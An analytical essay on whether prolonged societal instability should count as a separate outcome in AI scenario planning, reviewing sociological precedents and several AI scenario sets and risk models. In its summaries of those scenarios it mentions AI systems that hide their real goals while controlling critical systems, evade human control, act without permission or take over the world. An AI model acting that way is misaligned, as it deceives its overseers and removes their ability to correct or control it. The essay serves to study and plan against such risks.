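# Prolonged societal disorientation as a separate outcome in AI scenario planning

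## What societal disorientation means and why planners might count it separately

Societal disorientation is a proposed category in scenario planning for advanced AI. It describes a society that has not collapsed, but whose institutions, shared knowledge or economy are too unstable for people and governments to make plans they can rely on. Planners usually sort AI futures by whether they end in catastrophe or flourishing. Adding this category would let them count prolonged instability as a separate outcome.

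In a hypothetical country eight years into prolonged societal disorientation, elections are still held on time, shops are open and people have enough to eat. But parliament has rewritten the rules on AI in hiring every year, and the courts have twice struck down the new version before firms had finished complying with it. A video that appears to show a minister taking a bribe has circulated since the spring. Half the country thinks it was generated by AI, forensic laboratories disagree, and the minister is still in office. A nineteen-year-old who wants to be a radiographer cannot find out whether the job will exist when she finishes the course, which the college has already closed and reopened twice. Her father retrained at forty-five and again at forty-nine. The finance ministry publishes a five-year budget because the law requires it, but its staff don't use it.

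People who follow AI already worry about aspects of societal disorientation. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 5*, part of a 2026 canvass of experts, the basic-income advocate Scott Santens writes that a society becomes brittle when people feel that "no amount of effort guarantees stability". Another contributor, Stephan Adelson, writes in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* that he expects divisions over what counts as a fact to deepen. These are invited opinions without probabilities, so they are evidence of little beyond what informed people fear.

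### The definition and the terms around it

The definition covers three domains. Institutions are the legislatures, courts, agencies and schools that make rules and carry them out. Shared knowledge is the facts, and the ways of checking them, that people accept even when they disagree about what to do. The economy is jobs, prices and incomes. "Prolonged" means five years or more, as a working threshold, but it is harder to define how unstable a domain has to be. The test in every domain is whether people can plan reliably. A poor country can pass if its rules are steady, and wealth does not guarantee passing. Fast change does not necessarily mean failing, since people can plan around change they can see coming.

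A *scenario* is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Planners use it to test plans, not to predict. The account of the country above is a scenario. A *forecast* gives a probability or a number for a stated event that somebody can check later. For example, a forecaster might give a 30 per cent chance that unemployment in a named country will pass 12 per cent in some month before 2032. People easily confuse the two because each added detail makes a scenario feel more real, even though it makes the scenario less likely to happen exactly as described.

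A catastrophe is harm on a global scale, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and extinction is the clearest example. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures might threaten civilisation, distinguishes the two by whether humanity can recover. A catastrophe can remain non-existential if humans survive, enough of civilisation's capacity remains or can return, and people keep or can regain meaningful control over their affairs. Showing that AI could cause severe disruption is therefore a much weaker claim than showing that it could cause permanent loss.

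*Flourishing* is a lasting condition in which most people live well and keep a say in their future, so abundance would not qualify if most people had lost that say. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described something like it in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity*. In VentureBeat's *Between utopia and collapse*, Gary Grossman of the communications firm Edelman summarises the post as a steady climb to abundance under careful governance.

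The remaining terms are *stage* and *endpoint*. A stage is a condition that society passes through on the way to another, as when a currency crisis ends with a new currency. An endpoint is a condition that society never leaves, such as extinction. Disorientation doesn't fit either term well. Eight years is long for a stage, since it can span a professional training and two parliamentary terms, but nothing in the definition makes the condition permanent.

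One reason for a separate category is that the imagined country fits the other two poorly. Its people are alive and its capacity is intact, so it has not suffered a catastrophe, but nobody who lived there would call it flourishing. A planner with only those two categories has to force the country into one of them or put it in a residual category, which holds whatever the named categories leave out and which few people write plans for. Disorientation also calls for different plans from catastrophe. Food stockpiles and emergency powers would not help a college that cannot decide whether to train radiographers, but shorter courses and contracts that both sides can reopen might.

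An obvious objection is that every modern period feels disorienting to the people living through it, and the history of the idea partly supports this.

### Anomie, cultural lag, future shock and postnormal times

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim gave the oldest version of this idea, which he called anomie. In *Suicide* (1897), he found that suicides rose during financial crises. Vienna recorded 141 in 1872 and 216 in 1874, when a crash reached its height. Durkheim rejected the natural explanation, poverty, because suicides also rose in good times. In the boom that followed Italy's unification, wages rose and bread got cheaper, yet the suicide rate went from 31 per million in 1871 to 40.6 in 1877. Poverty-stricken Calabria had almost no suicides. He concluded that crises increase suicide because they are "disturbances of the collective order".

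Durkheim's explanation is based on expectations. He argued that human wants have no natural limit, so society sets one through a rough shared sense of what a labourer or an employer may fairly hope for. An abrupt change, welcome or unwelcome, destroys that shared sense, and a new one takes time to form. Until it does, nobody knows what is possible or fair. This period usually ends, but Durkheim thought that it no longer did in trade and industry, where anomie was "in a chronic state".

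Durkheim placed the condition in society because it arises when society's power to regulate fails. University of Chicago's *Suicide (1897)*, a summary of the book, explains that he treated suicide as a social fact that can be studied apart from individual cases. His statistics are crude by present standards, and comparing counts with dates cannot rule out better record-keeping or many other explanations. Still, if he was even partly right about booms, a planner who watches only for hardship will miss disorientation that comes with rising incomes.

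In his theory of cultural lag (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn distinguished material culture (tools, machines and buildings) from adaptive culture, the laws, customs and forms of government that help people live with those things. He argued that in modern times adaptive culture usually changes later than material culture, and that this delay causes a period of maladjustment.

Industrial accidents were one of Ogburn's examples. When tools were simple and accidents few, it was reasonable to make an injured worker sue a negligent employer. Factories caused many more injuries, but the old law stayed in force. An Illinois commission found that only 53 per cent of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years. Germany had a working alternative by 1884, so the American states already had an example to follow. Ogburn's reasons for such delays included that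 many state legislatures met only every second year, and that the people who would pay for a reform were seldom the people getting hurt.

Cultural lag is a property of societies, and Ogburn accepted that people can live through a good deal of it, so his concept is close to the working definition of disorientation. But it is hard to measure. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's history, reports that critics called it subjective, and argues that it appealed to social scientists who wanted to look impartial while taking sides. The charge of subjectivity seems fair, because to date the start of a lag, somebody has to decide when the law ought to have changed. Anyone who measures disorientation by how far institutions have fallen behind technology will have the same problem.

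In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler treated disorientation as a condition of individuals. He used the title phrase for "the shattering stress and disorientation" that people suffer when they meet too much change in too short a time, and he called it a disease. He argued that the speed of change does harm regardless of its direction. Most daily decisions are routine and take little effort, like catching the usual train. Novelty makes people think through decisions that used to be routine, and faster change leaves less time for each. Some people cope by denying that anything has changed, others by keeping up in one narrow speciality and ignoring the rest.

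Toffler extends his argument from individuals to societies by reasoning that if an entire generation goes through this, the result is "mass disorientation". That inference is shaky, because institutions exist partly to spare people decisions, and a country full of anxious individuals may still have courts that work. GZERO Media's *Maybe the future isn't so shocking after all* points out that the world did not fall apart after 1970 and that Toffler's book arguably underestimated society's ability to adapt. The phrase "future shock" may not have been Toffler's. According to Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman used it in a 1963 talk to educators to mean a "social paralysis", a condition of societies.

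Societal disorientation, as defined here, refers to institutions losing abilities such as planning, not to people feeling lost. The distinction matters in practice because feelings are much easier to survey than institutions. Pablo Fernandez Velasco, a philosopher who studies disorientation, told The Irish Times in 2023 that people have an implicit sense of how well they are finding their way, and feel disoriented when something goes wrong with the navigation. Surveys he and colleagues ran during the Covid pandemic found widespread social disorientation, and he warned that one kind can lead to another, as when doubt about what is true spreads into politics. But a population can feel lost while its courts and statistics office do their jobs, or feel fine for years while ministries lose the ability to plan.

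In *Welcome to postnormal times* (2010), Ziauddin Sardar again applied the condition to whole societies. He described "an in-between period" in which old orthodoxies are dying and new ones have yet to appear, and he named complexity, chaos and contradictions as the forces behind it. In his examples, the disruption comes mostly from dense connection. After the American government refused to rescue Lehman Brothers in September 2008, banks in several countries began to fail at once for the same reasons. In 2000, a small group of British truckers with mobile phones moved from one fuel depot to the next, stopped the lorries from leaving, and nearly brought the country to a halt. Faster lawmaking, the natural remedy for Ogburn's problem, would not obviously have prevented either event.

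Sardar hoped that societies would imagine their way into a new normal, which makes postnormal times a transitional stage, though in a later reply to critics he wrote of a postnormal "extended present". The weak spot in his account is its baseline of normal times, which is hard to match to any actual decade. In those times, the economy grows steadily, politicians by and large keep to accepted principles, and dictators know where to draw the line.

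Four writers in a little over a century each found a version of societal disorientation in their own time, which weakens the case for treating it as a distinct outcome. Perhaps industrial societies always have a mild form of it. If so, the category is useful only if its threshold is high enough to exclude ordinary modern life.

### An early prediction about AI, and the lack of a name

Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and the director of the documentary *Inside Job*, applied this idea to AI in his Project Syndicate column *Our AI Near-Future*. He wrote that "neither nirvana nor human extinction will come anytime soon" and that people should expect "many years of instability". The column is dated 3 January 2025 on his Project Syndicate author page, with an earlier listing in December 2024.

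His reason is close to Ogburn's. He saw a series of races between the technology and human institutions, with the institutions so far well behind. His examples cover all three domains. Job losses would often come with little warning, while national output might still grow smoothly, so a planner who tracked only growth could miss the whole period of disorientation. Cheap AI-driven weapons would make tanks, ships and aircraft vulnerable and so unsettle the military power of states. Within about a decade, possibly sooner, nobody might be able to say with certainty what is real.

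Ferguson went further in a 2026 column, which the New Zealand site interest.co.nz reprinted as *Charles Ferguson worries that our policymaking infrastructure is incapable of comprehending…* He called the machinery of conventional policymaking "no match for AI" and asked how trusted news sources could verify thousands of images that contradict one another. He discloses stakes in Nvidia, many AI start-ups and six AI venture funds. These holdings give him more reason to believe that AI will be transformative than to predict disorder.

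The 2025 prediction is direct, but it has no probability or end date, and Ferguson did not specify what would count as instability. It therefore cannot be scored and is not a forecast in the sense used above.

He didn't name the condition either, and no standard name has emerged since. "Societal disorientation" is a proposed term with no founding text. Grossman, in the VentureBeat piece, writes of a "murky middle" in which some communities thrive while others fray. Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, describes individuals, institutions and whole governments whose ability to make sound decisions fails under the volume and complexity of what they have to process. That concept is similar, but its name specifies one cause, and Lahlou is mainly interested in overload as a link between AI's present harms and its long-term risks. "Permacrisis" is broader.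 The Bookseller's *Permacrisis named word of the year by Collins Dictionary* (2022) gives its meaning as "an extended period of instability and insecurity", which would also cover a long war. Anyone searching for earlier work will need all of these terms.

A planner who wants to use the category first has to check how existing AI scenarios treat long instability, and then decide whether it is an outcome or a stage on the way to one. The planner next needs a definition precise enough that two people looking at the same country would agree on whether it applies, and then measures for each of the three domains. The planner can then count past cases to get a base rate, ask forecasters for probabilities and choose early signs to watch. The last step is to test real plans against the scenario and see whether any decision changes.

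## What existing AI scenarios do with long instability

Before adding prolonged disorientation to a set of scenarios, a planner should check whether the set already includes it under another name. It is enough to ask whether any scenario describes long instability and, if so, whether that scenario has its own name, specifies a duration, and is separate from the scenarios that end in catastrophe.

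Almost every AI scenario contains bad news, so the first question has to be answered with the planning test. High unemployment counts only if people can't tell what to train for, or firms can't tell what to invest in. Names matter because people plan for what they can refer to. It is easier for a civil servant to ask how a policy would fare in "Take-Off" than in an unnamed condition that appears in parts of three scenarios. Duration matters because a ministry might get through two bad years on its reserves, but not eight. If instability appears only as the lead-up to a disaster, anyone who plans for it will end up planning for the disaster.

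### Instability in pieces: the UK government's scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) came out in June 2026, and its purpose is to let government departments test their policies against different AI futures. It starts from six "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a great deal and that nobody can yet settle:

- how capable AI becomes
- how widely companies and countries share in building it and have access to it
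- how secure and controllable it is
- how deeply people and firms adopt it
- how much labour it displaces
- how far nations cooperate over it

Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5. On labour displacement, a 1 means that AI mostly helps workers and creates many new roles, and a 5 means that it mostly replaces them. On security, a 1 means that AI systems often evade human control, and a 5 means that they do what their operators intend. A high score is therefore good on some scales and bad on others. The scores are also relative to what the office thought plausible by 2030. Even a 1 on capability means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, and even a 5 on security allows some malicious use.

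The method comes from the first edition, which the office built in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. Analysts discarded the implausible and incoherent ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. For the new edition, the office rewrote all the scenarios and made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, where before it had been part of adoption. The new scenarios score as follows.

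| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI disrupts less than people expected. Augmented Growth, the hopeful scenario, has an economic boom and steady unemployment. Most of the instability is in the other three. In Open Frontier, AI progress slows, but models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones. Attackers generally outpace defenders, AI-generated content causes international incidents, and firms in the most exposed sectors lay off junior staff. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the workers whom AI replaces find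 new jobs, and entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors. AI also gives everyone expert skills such as legal drafting, and institutions cannot cope. In Take-Off, the economy grows rapidly, unemployment is even higher, and an AI system that controls critical systems hides its real goals.

Together, these elements would describe most of a disoriented country, but no scenario in the set combines them, and the set has no name for the combination. The scales wouldn't show it either. Slow Burn scores 4 out of 5 on security, even though synthetic media in that scenario routinely creates false narratives about major events and hostile states use AI agents to persuade voters before elections. So shared knowledge is in trouble even in the mildest scenario. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the six uncertainties do not explicitly focus on effects on society, and it invites policymakers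 to develop those themselves.

The scenarios also omit any intervention by the British government, a deliberate choice that lets departments test their own policies. This is sensible, but it excludes one of the likeliest sources of disorientation, the government's own changes of policy. The scenarios therefore could not include the imagined country, which issues new rules on AI in hiring every year.

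The main narratives of Transformation Economy and Take-Off are also too short to show prolonged disorientation, because displacement starts in 2029 and they stop at 2030. Each scenario has a short outlook to 2040. In the one for Transformation Economy, displaced workers eventually find jobs in care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages, and unemployment may stabilize. The risk then is a lasting two-tier economy. That would be bad, but people might be able to plan around it, in which case it would no longer meet the test for disorientation after a few years.

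The office assigns its scenarios no likelihoods, and it expects the real future to mix elements of all five or to pass from one into another. A decade that began as Open Frontier and turned into Transformation Economy might well be disorienting throughout. But someone has to think of that combination and write it down, and people who use a scenario set tend to drop some of the scenarios. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because all three assume advanced AI. It extended these further into the future but dropped Open Frontier, the only scenario in which AI progress slows and serious disruption happens anyway.

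### Named but brief: the Centre for Future Generations

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, comes closer. Its five scenarios differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. Two of the ten endings are plainly catastrophic or close to it. In "Hot war", a conflict over Taiwan approaches nuclear use, and in "Loss of control", AI systems take over the world. Four others contain a good deal of instability.

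The best match is "Multipolar world", the alternative to "Hot war". A Chinese blockade of Taiwan leads to a nuclear standoff, and the United States and China agree to pause some military AI programmes. Neither side can check whether the other is complying. Governments also restrict ordinary commercial use of AI because it has become hard to distinguish from secret training, and markets fall further. Crises flare up and recede. Schools struggle to prepare students for a future that nobody can describe, and many workers stop investing in their careers and spend more time with their families. The change in workers' behaviour illustrates the planning test, because people have concluded that long-term effort is no longer worthwhile.

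The other three scenarios fit less well. In "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful downloadable model, ransomware hits shops and local governments, and trust in digital news erodes. But it ends in a new equilibrium based on constant vigilance, which firms can budget for. "Silicon blackmail" is mainly about the power of a handful of American companies that can threaten to cut Europe off, although parents in it also wonder what work will be left for their children. The instability in "Unstable pause" is mostly diplomatic, since it concerns an agreement between Washington and Beijing that neither trusts.

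The Centre for Future Generations did not originally plan its "Multipolar world" scenario. It says it first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but people who commented on the drafts suggested that states might act with more restraint and settle into a long, polarised standoff. The centre kept both outcomes because it decided they called for different policies. This is one case, but it supports the argument for treating long instability as a separate category, because capable people who had spent months on the problem included it only after others suggested it.

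The method also helps explain why instability has no scenario of its own. The centre began with 25 factors and cut them to nine, treating each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These allow 512 combinations, which the team reduced to about ten. To keep the nine factors as independent as possible, it dropped those that were mainly causes of others, including public backlash and a global economic crisis, or mainly effects, including job loss. That is reasonable for mapping how AI might develop, but the dropped factors bear most directly on whether people can plan. The resulting scenarios therefore differ primarily in what happens to AI and only secondarily in what happens to society.

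All ten endings have dates, as the third question requires, but the periods they cover are short. "Multipolar world" runs from mid-2028 to late 2029. "Unstable pause", the longest of the four, lasts about two and a half years. None comes near the five-year threshold. "Multipolar world" ends with a hope that tamper-proof chips could make the truce checkable if peace holds for two more years, but even if that happened on schedule, the whole episode would last less than five years. "Loss of control" has an epilogue that reaches the year 2196. It describes what happens to humanity over a century and a half of AI rule, but not what happens to the workers who gave up on their careers in 2029, or whether they ever went back to them.

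### A decade adrift

The fullest description of prolonged disorientation is in *Global Trends 2040*, whose scenarios are not mainly about AI. The US National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), published the report in 2021. Its chapter *Scenarios for 2040* describes five possible worlds, based on three questions: how severe the coming global challenges are, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states choose to prioritise. ODNI says the aim was "to widen the aperture as to the possibilities".

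In "A World Adrift", one of the five scenarios, many economies never fully recover from the Covid pandemic. By the late 2020s, debt, ageing populations and repeated climate disasters have used up the money for education and research. Crises arrive gradually and one at a time, so governments never win support for more than emergency relief. Polarised societies alternate between deadlock and "wild policy swings". Firms stop investing and hiring because they cannot predict the next crisis or the official response to it. North America and Europe sink into slow growth that many people compare to Japan's "lost decade" of the 1990s. In 2040 the international system is still "directionless, chaotic, and volatile".

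"A World Adrift" meets all four criteria. The instability lasts more than ten years, has a name, and is distinct from "Tragedy and Mobilization", the scenario in which devastating environmental crises set off revolutionary change. The council grouped "A World Adrift" with futures in which problems gradually get worse, and "Tragedy and Mobilization" with those of radical change. The mechanism also fits, because the economic damage comes from uncertainty about what governments will do next.

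The scenario only partly matches prolonged disorientation. It includes little about shared knowledge beyond a remark that social media shapes the polarised societies. Several developing countries suffer state failure, which is worse than disorientation. China has many of the same troubles but copes better, so a planner would have to specify whose disorientation is at issue. Technology features mainly because it "fails to provide solutions". Anyone using the scenario for AI has to reverse that assumption and ask what happens if technology works extremely well and the political deadlock remains.

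Most AI scenario sets are too short to show a long period of instability, but some academic work covers so much time that such a period disappears. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) sort the whole future into four classes, over times of up to a trillion years. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. A technological transformation trajectory puts it on a fundamentally different course, and an astronomical trajectory takes it into space. Baum and colleagues consider futures outside these classes unlikely, although some futures fit more than one.

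A disoriented society would probably count as status quo in Baum and colleagues' classification. They draw their illustrative trajectories by the total size of civilisation, and disorientation need not shrink the population or even the economy. They also allow the status quo class some change, as long as the important attributes stay recognisable to people today. They mention that slow catastrophes leave more time to adapt but may create more durable conditions, though they write mainly about fast ones. None of this is evidence that prolonged disorientation is unlikely or unimportant, because the classification is built for spans such as a million years and need not capture a single decade. But a planner who used the four classes for the 2030s would probably record a disoriented country as largely unchanged.

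### Barak's "hot mess"

The closest term for this condition in recent writing on AI is "hot mess", from Boaz Barak's essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI. He and Scott Aaronson had earlier sorted AI futures into five worlds. In this essay, he imagines that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks how it could have happened.

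Barak sorts the ways AGI could go badly into five groups. Four are familiar: people use AI to cause a catastrophe, AI escapes human control, a few people seize power, or authoritarian countries come to dominate democracies. The fifth is the hot mess, in which things turn out very badly without any single event or cause to blame. Barak calls it a "catch-all", a mixture of "none of the above" and "all of the above". He guesses that if AGI does go badly, this is the most likely way. He compares it to the First World War, which no party meant to become a four-year global conflict.

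Most elements of this scenario are weaker versions of those in the other scenario families. AI accidents frighten people and undermine confidence even when they aren't catastrophic, and inequality damages social cohesion even without creating a permanent underclass. Disinformation and economic pain reduce trust and make politics more volatile. Policy swings between wide use of AI, for growth and national security, and restrictions that follow a popular backlash. At worst, the public goes without medical AI and self-driving cars while autonomous weapons advance rapidly. Countries fail to cooperate and grow more suspicious. Nuclear powers worry that AI-based defences will soon make their arsenals useless, which gives them a reason to use the weapons first. Barak adds that the growth in AI's abilities is itself unsettling, including to him.

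His example shows how such things might combine. People blame AI for heavy job losses, fairly or not, and public opinion sours. Data centre construction slows, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most profitable clients, which widens the gap in access. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and keeps all new models from general release, partly because it wants the computing power for itself. The best AI now exists only inside the laboratories and the security services. Rumours about it spread, partly because of one or two incidents in which a secret model acts in the outside world without permission. China gives up on open models and begins a secret programme, and the mood starts to resemble the race for the hydrogen bomb. One side then believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted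 to strike first.

Until its last step, this is a good account of disorientation. Workers, companies and governments each respond sensibly enough to the latest shock, and each response makes the next few years harder to predict. The last step goes from disorientation to catastrophe, and whether instability tends to lead there is a separate question. Barak's category is a problem for the audit because it includes both outcomes. He defines it by its many causes rather than by the condition society ends up in. A nuclear war with ten causes would count as a hot mess. Fifteen years of instability caused entirely by disinformation might not, because it would have only one cause and might not be bad enough either.

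A catch-all category includes any bad outcome with several causes, and most large historical disasters had several, so it would probably be the most likely of the five. His guess is therefore a good reason to doubt simple scenarios with one villain, but weak evidence that prolonged disorientation in particular is likely. He also gives no number or duration, and he asks readers not to take the year in the title literally.

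The most useful part of the essay for planners may be the trade-off between controlling AI and distributing it. Fear of misuse is a reason for control, such as restricting the strongest models to trusted users and limiting open release. But if the fear is that a few people will seize power, that is a reason to spread AI widely and make sure that courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens have strong models too. A measure against one danger can therefore worsen another. In Barak's example, the ban on general release is a natural response to terrorism, but it also moves AI development into secrecy and sets off the race.

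Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to end well, but he leans towards distribution. That preference suits OpenAI, which sells access to its models, so it deserves more caution than his list of harms. Whichever side is right, the trade-off matters for disorientation, because a hospital could adapt to tight control or to wide access, but not to a government that switches between them after every incident. His suggestions for making a hot mess less likely include better technical safety, because it makes AI more predictable, and sharing the economic gains widely enough that most people don't bear the pain while a few benefit. He is less sure that pausing AI development would help, since societies don't always use extra time well, and while they reacted quickly to Covid, they have been slow on climate change.

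### The audit's results

| Set | Does it describe long instability? | Is it named? | Is a duration given? | Is it separate from catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | In pieces, mainly across three of five scenarios | No | No. Narratives stop at 2030, with brief outlooks to 2040 | Only partly. Take-Off also contains the existential threat |
| Centre for Future Generations | Instability yes, but not long. Closest in "Multipolar world" | Yes, under four names | Yes, from about one and a half to two and a half years | Yes |
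| ODNI | Yes, in "A World Adrift" | Yes | Yes, from the late 2020s to 2040 | Yes |
| Baum and colleagues | No. It would probably count as status quo | No | No | Yes, but only by being invisible |
| Barak | Yes, in the "hot mess" | Yes | No | No |

Only *Global Trends 2040* covers all of prolonged disorientation, though under another name, and its version hardly involves AI. "Multipolar world" would qualify if it ran several years longer. Barak uses the same name and describes the same mechanism, but his category also includes wars and other disasters. The British set spreads the condition across three scenarios, Open Frontier, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and a fourth, Slow Burn, includes some of the damage to shared knowledge.

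Both AI policy sets sort futures by what AI is like and who controls it, but disorientation is a condition of society that several kinds of AI could cause. A sixth scenario called "Disorientation" would overlap with three of the existing British ones. A seventh scale that scored every scenario on how far ahead people and governments can plan would fit better, and departments could see from it which futures had the problem and for how long.

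## Whether disorientation is an outcome or a stage on the way to one

Barak's "hot mess" begins as disorientation and ends with a nuclear power tempted to strike first. If long instability usually ends like that, a planner may not need a separate category for it.

Someone who cares mainly about existential catastrophe could object that a separate category for instability would count the same danger twice. Permanent loss takes away everything humanity might have done later, while eight bad years leave the future open, however miserable they are. On this view, instability matters only as far as it makes permanent loss more likely, so it belongs inside the catastrophe scenarios as one of the causes.

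Whether disorientation is an outcome or a stage is partly a moral question about how much recoverable harm should count, which matters when a planner has to choose between plans. It is also partly a question about how events unfold, which depends on whether instability leads to catastrophe, whether catastrophe requires instability, and how long the instability would last.

### Instability as a road to catastrophe

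Most writing about AI and existential risk describes a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) seizing the world's resources in pursuit of a trivial goal. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions, each survivable, build up and weaken society's ability to absorb the next one. Eventually a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger can be modest because most of the damage has already happened.

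She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance spreads along the connections between the parts, grows as other failures add to it, and finally pushes the whole system past a threshold. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions with each round.

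Her main illustration is a story set in 2040. Rapid and unmanaged use of AI since the late 2020s has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, and companies have to keep separate systems for each. Deepfakes and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and years of disinformation help turn the blackouts into civil unrest. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

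Up to the cyberattack, this is a fair description of prolonged disorientation in all three domains, and the economic part has lasted more than ten years. Kasirzadeh would still treat it as a stage. In her graph of the two hypotheses, the line for the accumulative hypothesis zigzags upwards to catastrophe. The zigzags represent local recoveries within a trend towards greater fragility. The time axis has no units, so the graph is consistent with either three or sixty years of instability.

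I find nothing in the argument that forces the line to end in catastrophe.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without permanent loss to humanity, and answers that the modern world is so interconnected that a collapse in one region can quickly have global effects. Her example is Covid, which showed that a shock can spread everywhere within months, but not that the world can't recover from one. Some of the same connections also carried the vaccines. She doesn't specify where the critical thresholds are, so a planner can't use the hypothesis to tell whether a given country is near one.

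A society can also be fragile without being disoriented. A city whose fridges and door locks are full of security holes is fragile, but its residents can plan well until somebody exploits those holes.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, says more about the middle of the process. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and his model of one consists of three claims:

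- **HARMS:** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment.
- **INTERACTION:** Together these will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- **CATASTROPHE:** The combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales defends INTERACTION by describing how harms from AI could reduce society's capacity to deal with problems of any kind. Rising inequality leaves many people wanting to join the elite but unable to. Some of them try to overthrow it, with support from an alienated public, and the conflict can produce chronic instability. Responding to one harm also uses up the money and staff needed for others, as when British hospitals had little spare capacity at the peaks of Covid. A long series of disasters brings fatigue. Rich people with private hospitals and gated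 communities notice less of the damage and have less reason to act. Disinformation also makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

In Bales's model, chronic instability results from some harms and causes others. He sees three ways it could lead to existential catastrophe. A small group could gain extreme and lasting power, people could hand over most decisions to AI systems that compete on behalf of narrow interests, or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak and divided to stop them.

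He also describes feedback loops. Disinformation could damage the economy, the resulting unemployment could alienate people, and alienated people might believe more disinformation. He worries most about loops that weaken slowly or not at all. A loop that weakened might leave society in a bad condition that gets no worse, which could be prolonged disorientation without a later catastrophe. Bales does not estimate which kind of loop AI would produce.

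Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to engage with it, at least with AI tools and more agile institutions, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. These are roughly the conditions under which disorientation could last, since a world dictator or a runaway AI would probably end it. He accepts that the conditions may hold only briefly, but thinks even a short period could be important to get through well.

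He compares his method to the way NASA studies how a mission could fail. He therefore concentrates on cases where harms outweigh benefits, and gives little space to helpful interactions, such as a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation. That is a reasonable way to study a danger, but it can't show how often disorientation would lead to catastrophe, and the objection depends on that frequency.

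*Catastrophe through Chaos* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a dangerous period of six months to three years, during which society moves from transformative AI, which can do nearly all office work, to superintelligence. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but wrote the post in a personal capacity. In his scenario, at least three companies are within six months of one another. Developers can control transformative AI well enough to gain a great strategic advantage from it, but they don't know how to control the systems that follow.

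Everyone then behaves plausibly, given their incentives and the time pressure. Companies race because their rivals do, and governments let them because other countries might get there first. War, a man-made pandemic, a power grab by a company or a country, and loss of control over AI all become serious possibilities at about the same time, and at least one of them happens. Hobbhahn compares the mood to Cold War tension combined with the confused beginning of the First World War.

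This is how he expects a catastrophe to happen if there is one. It isn't his median expectation for the future, and he thinks AI development could plausibly go very well. The tense period he describes would last three years at most, which is also too short to count as prolonged disorientation.

A reader's comment under Hobbhahn's post describes a slower version. In 2030, superintelligence is still a decade away, but cheap robots have caused mass unemployment. The government introduces a basic income, but people dislike it because they want their jobs back. The opposition takes power and bans automation. The jobs don't return, because countries that kept automating can outcompete this one in every market. Though only a story, it shows how a small change in the assumed speed of AI progress can turn a brief crisis into years of failed policies.

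### Catastrophe without disorder

An existential catastrophe could also arrive in good order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the case in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
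3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use economic power to influence regulation.
6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to secure their own survival.

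The argument is clearest for states. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has good reasons to educate them and keep them reasonably content. It has fewer such reasons if its taxes come from AI companies and it uses machines for policing. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

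Disempowerment doesn't require turmoil. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep or even gain wealth while losing influence. Growth and apparent prosperity could hide the change. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services might improve. AI-run security forces could prevent unrest before it started, which would remove both the visible instability and people's last means of protest. People struggle to get necessities only in the more extreme version, absolute disempowerment, and even then the economy still looks rich.

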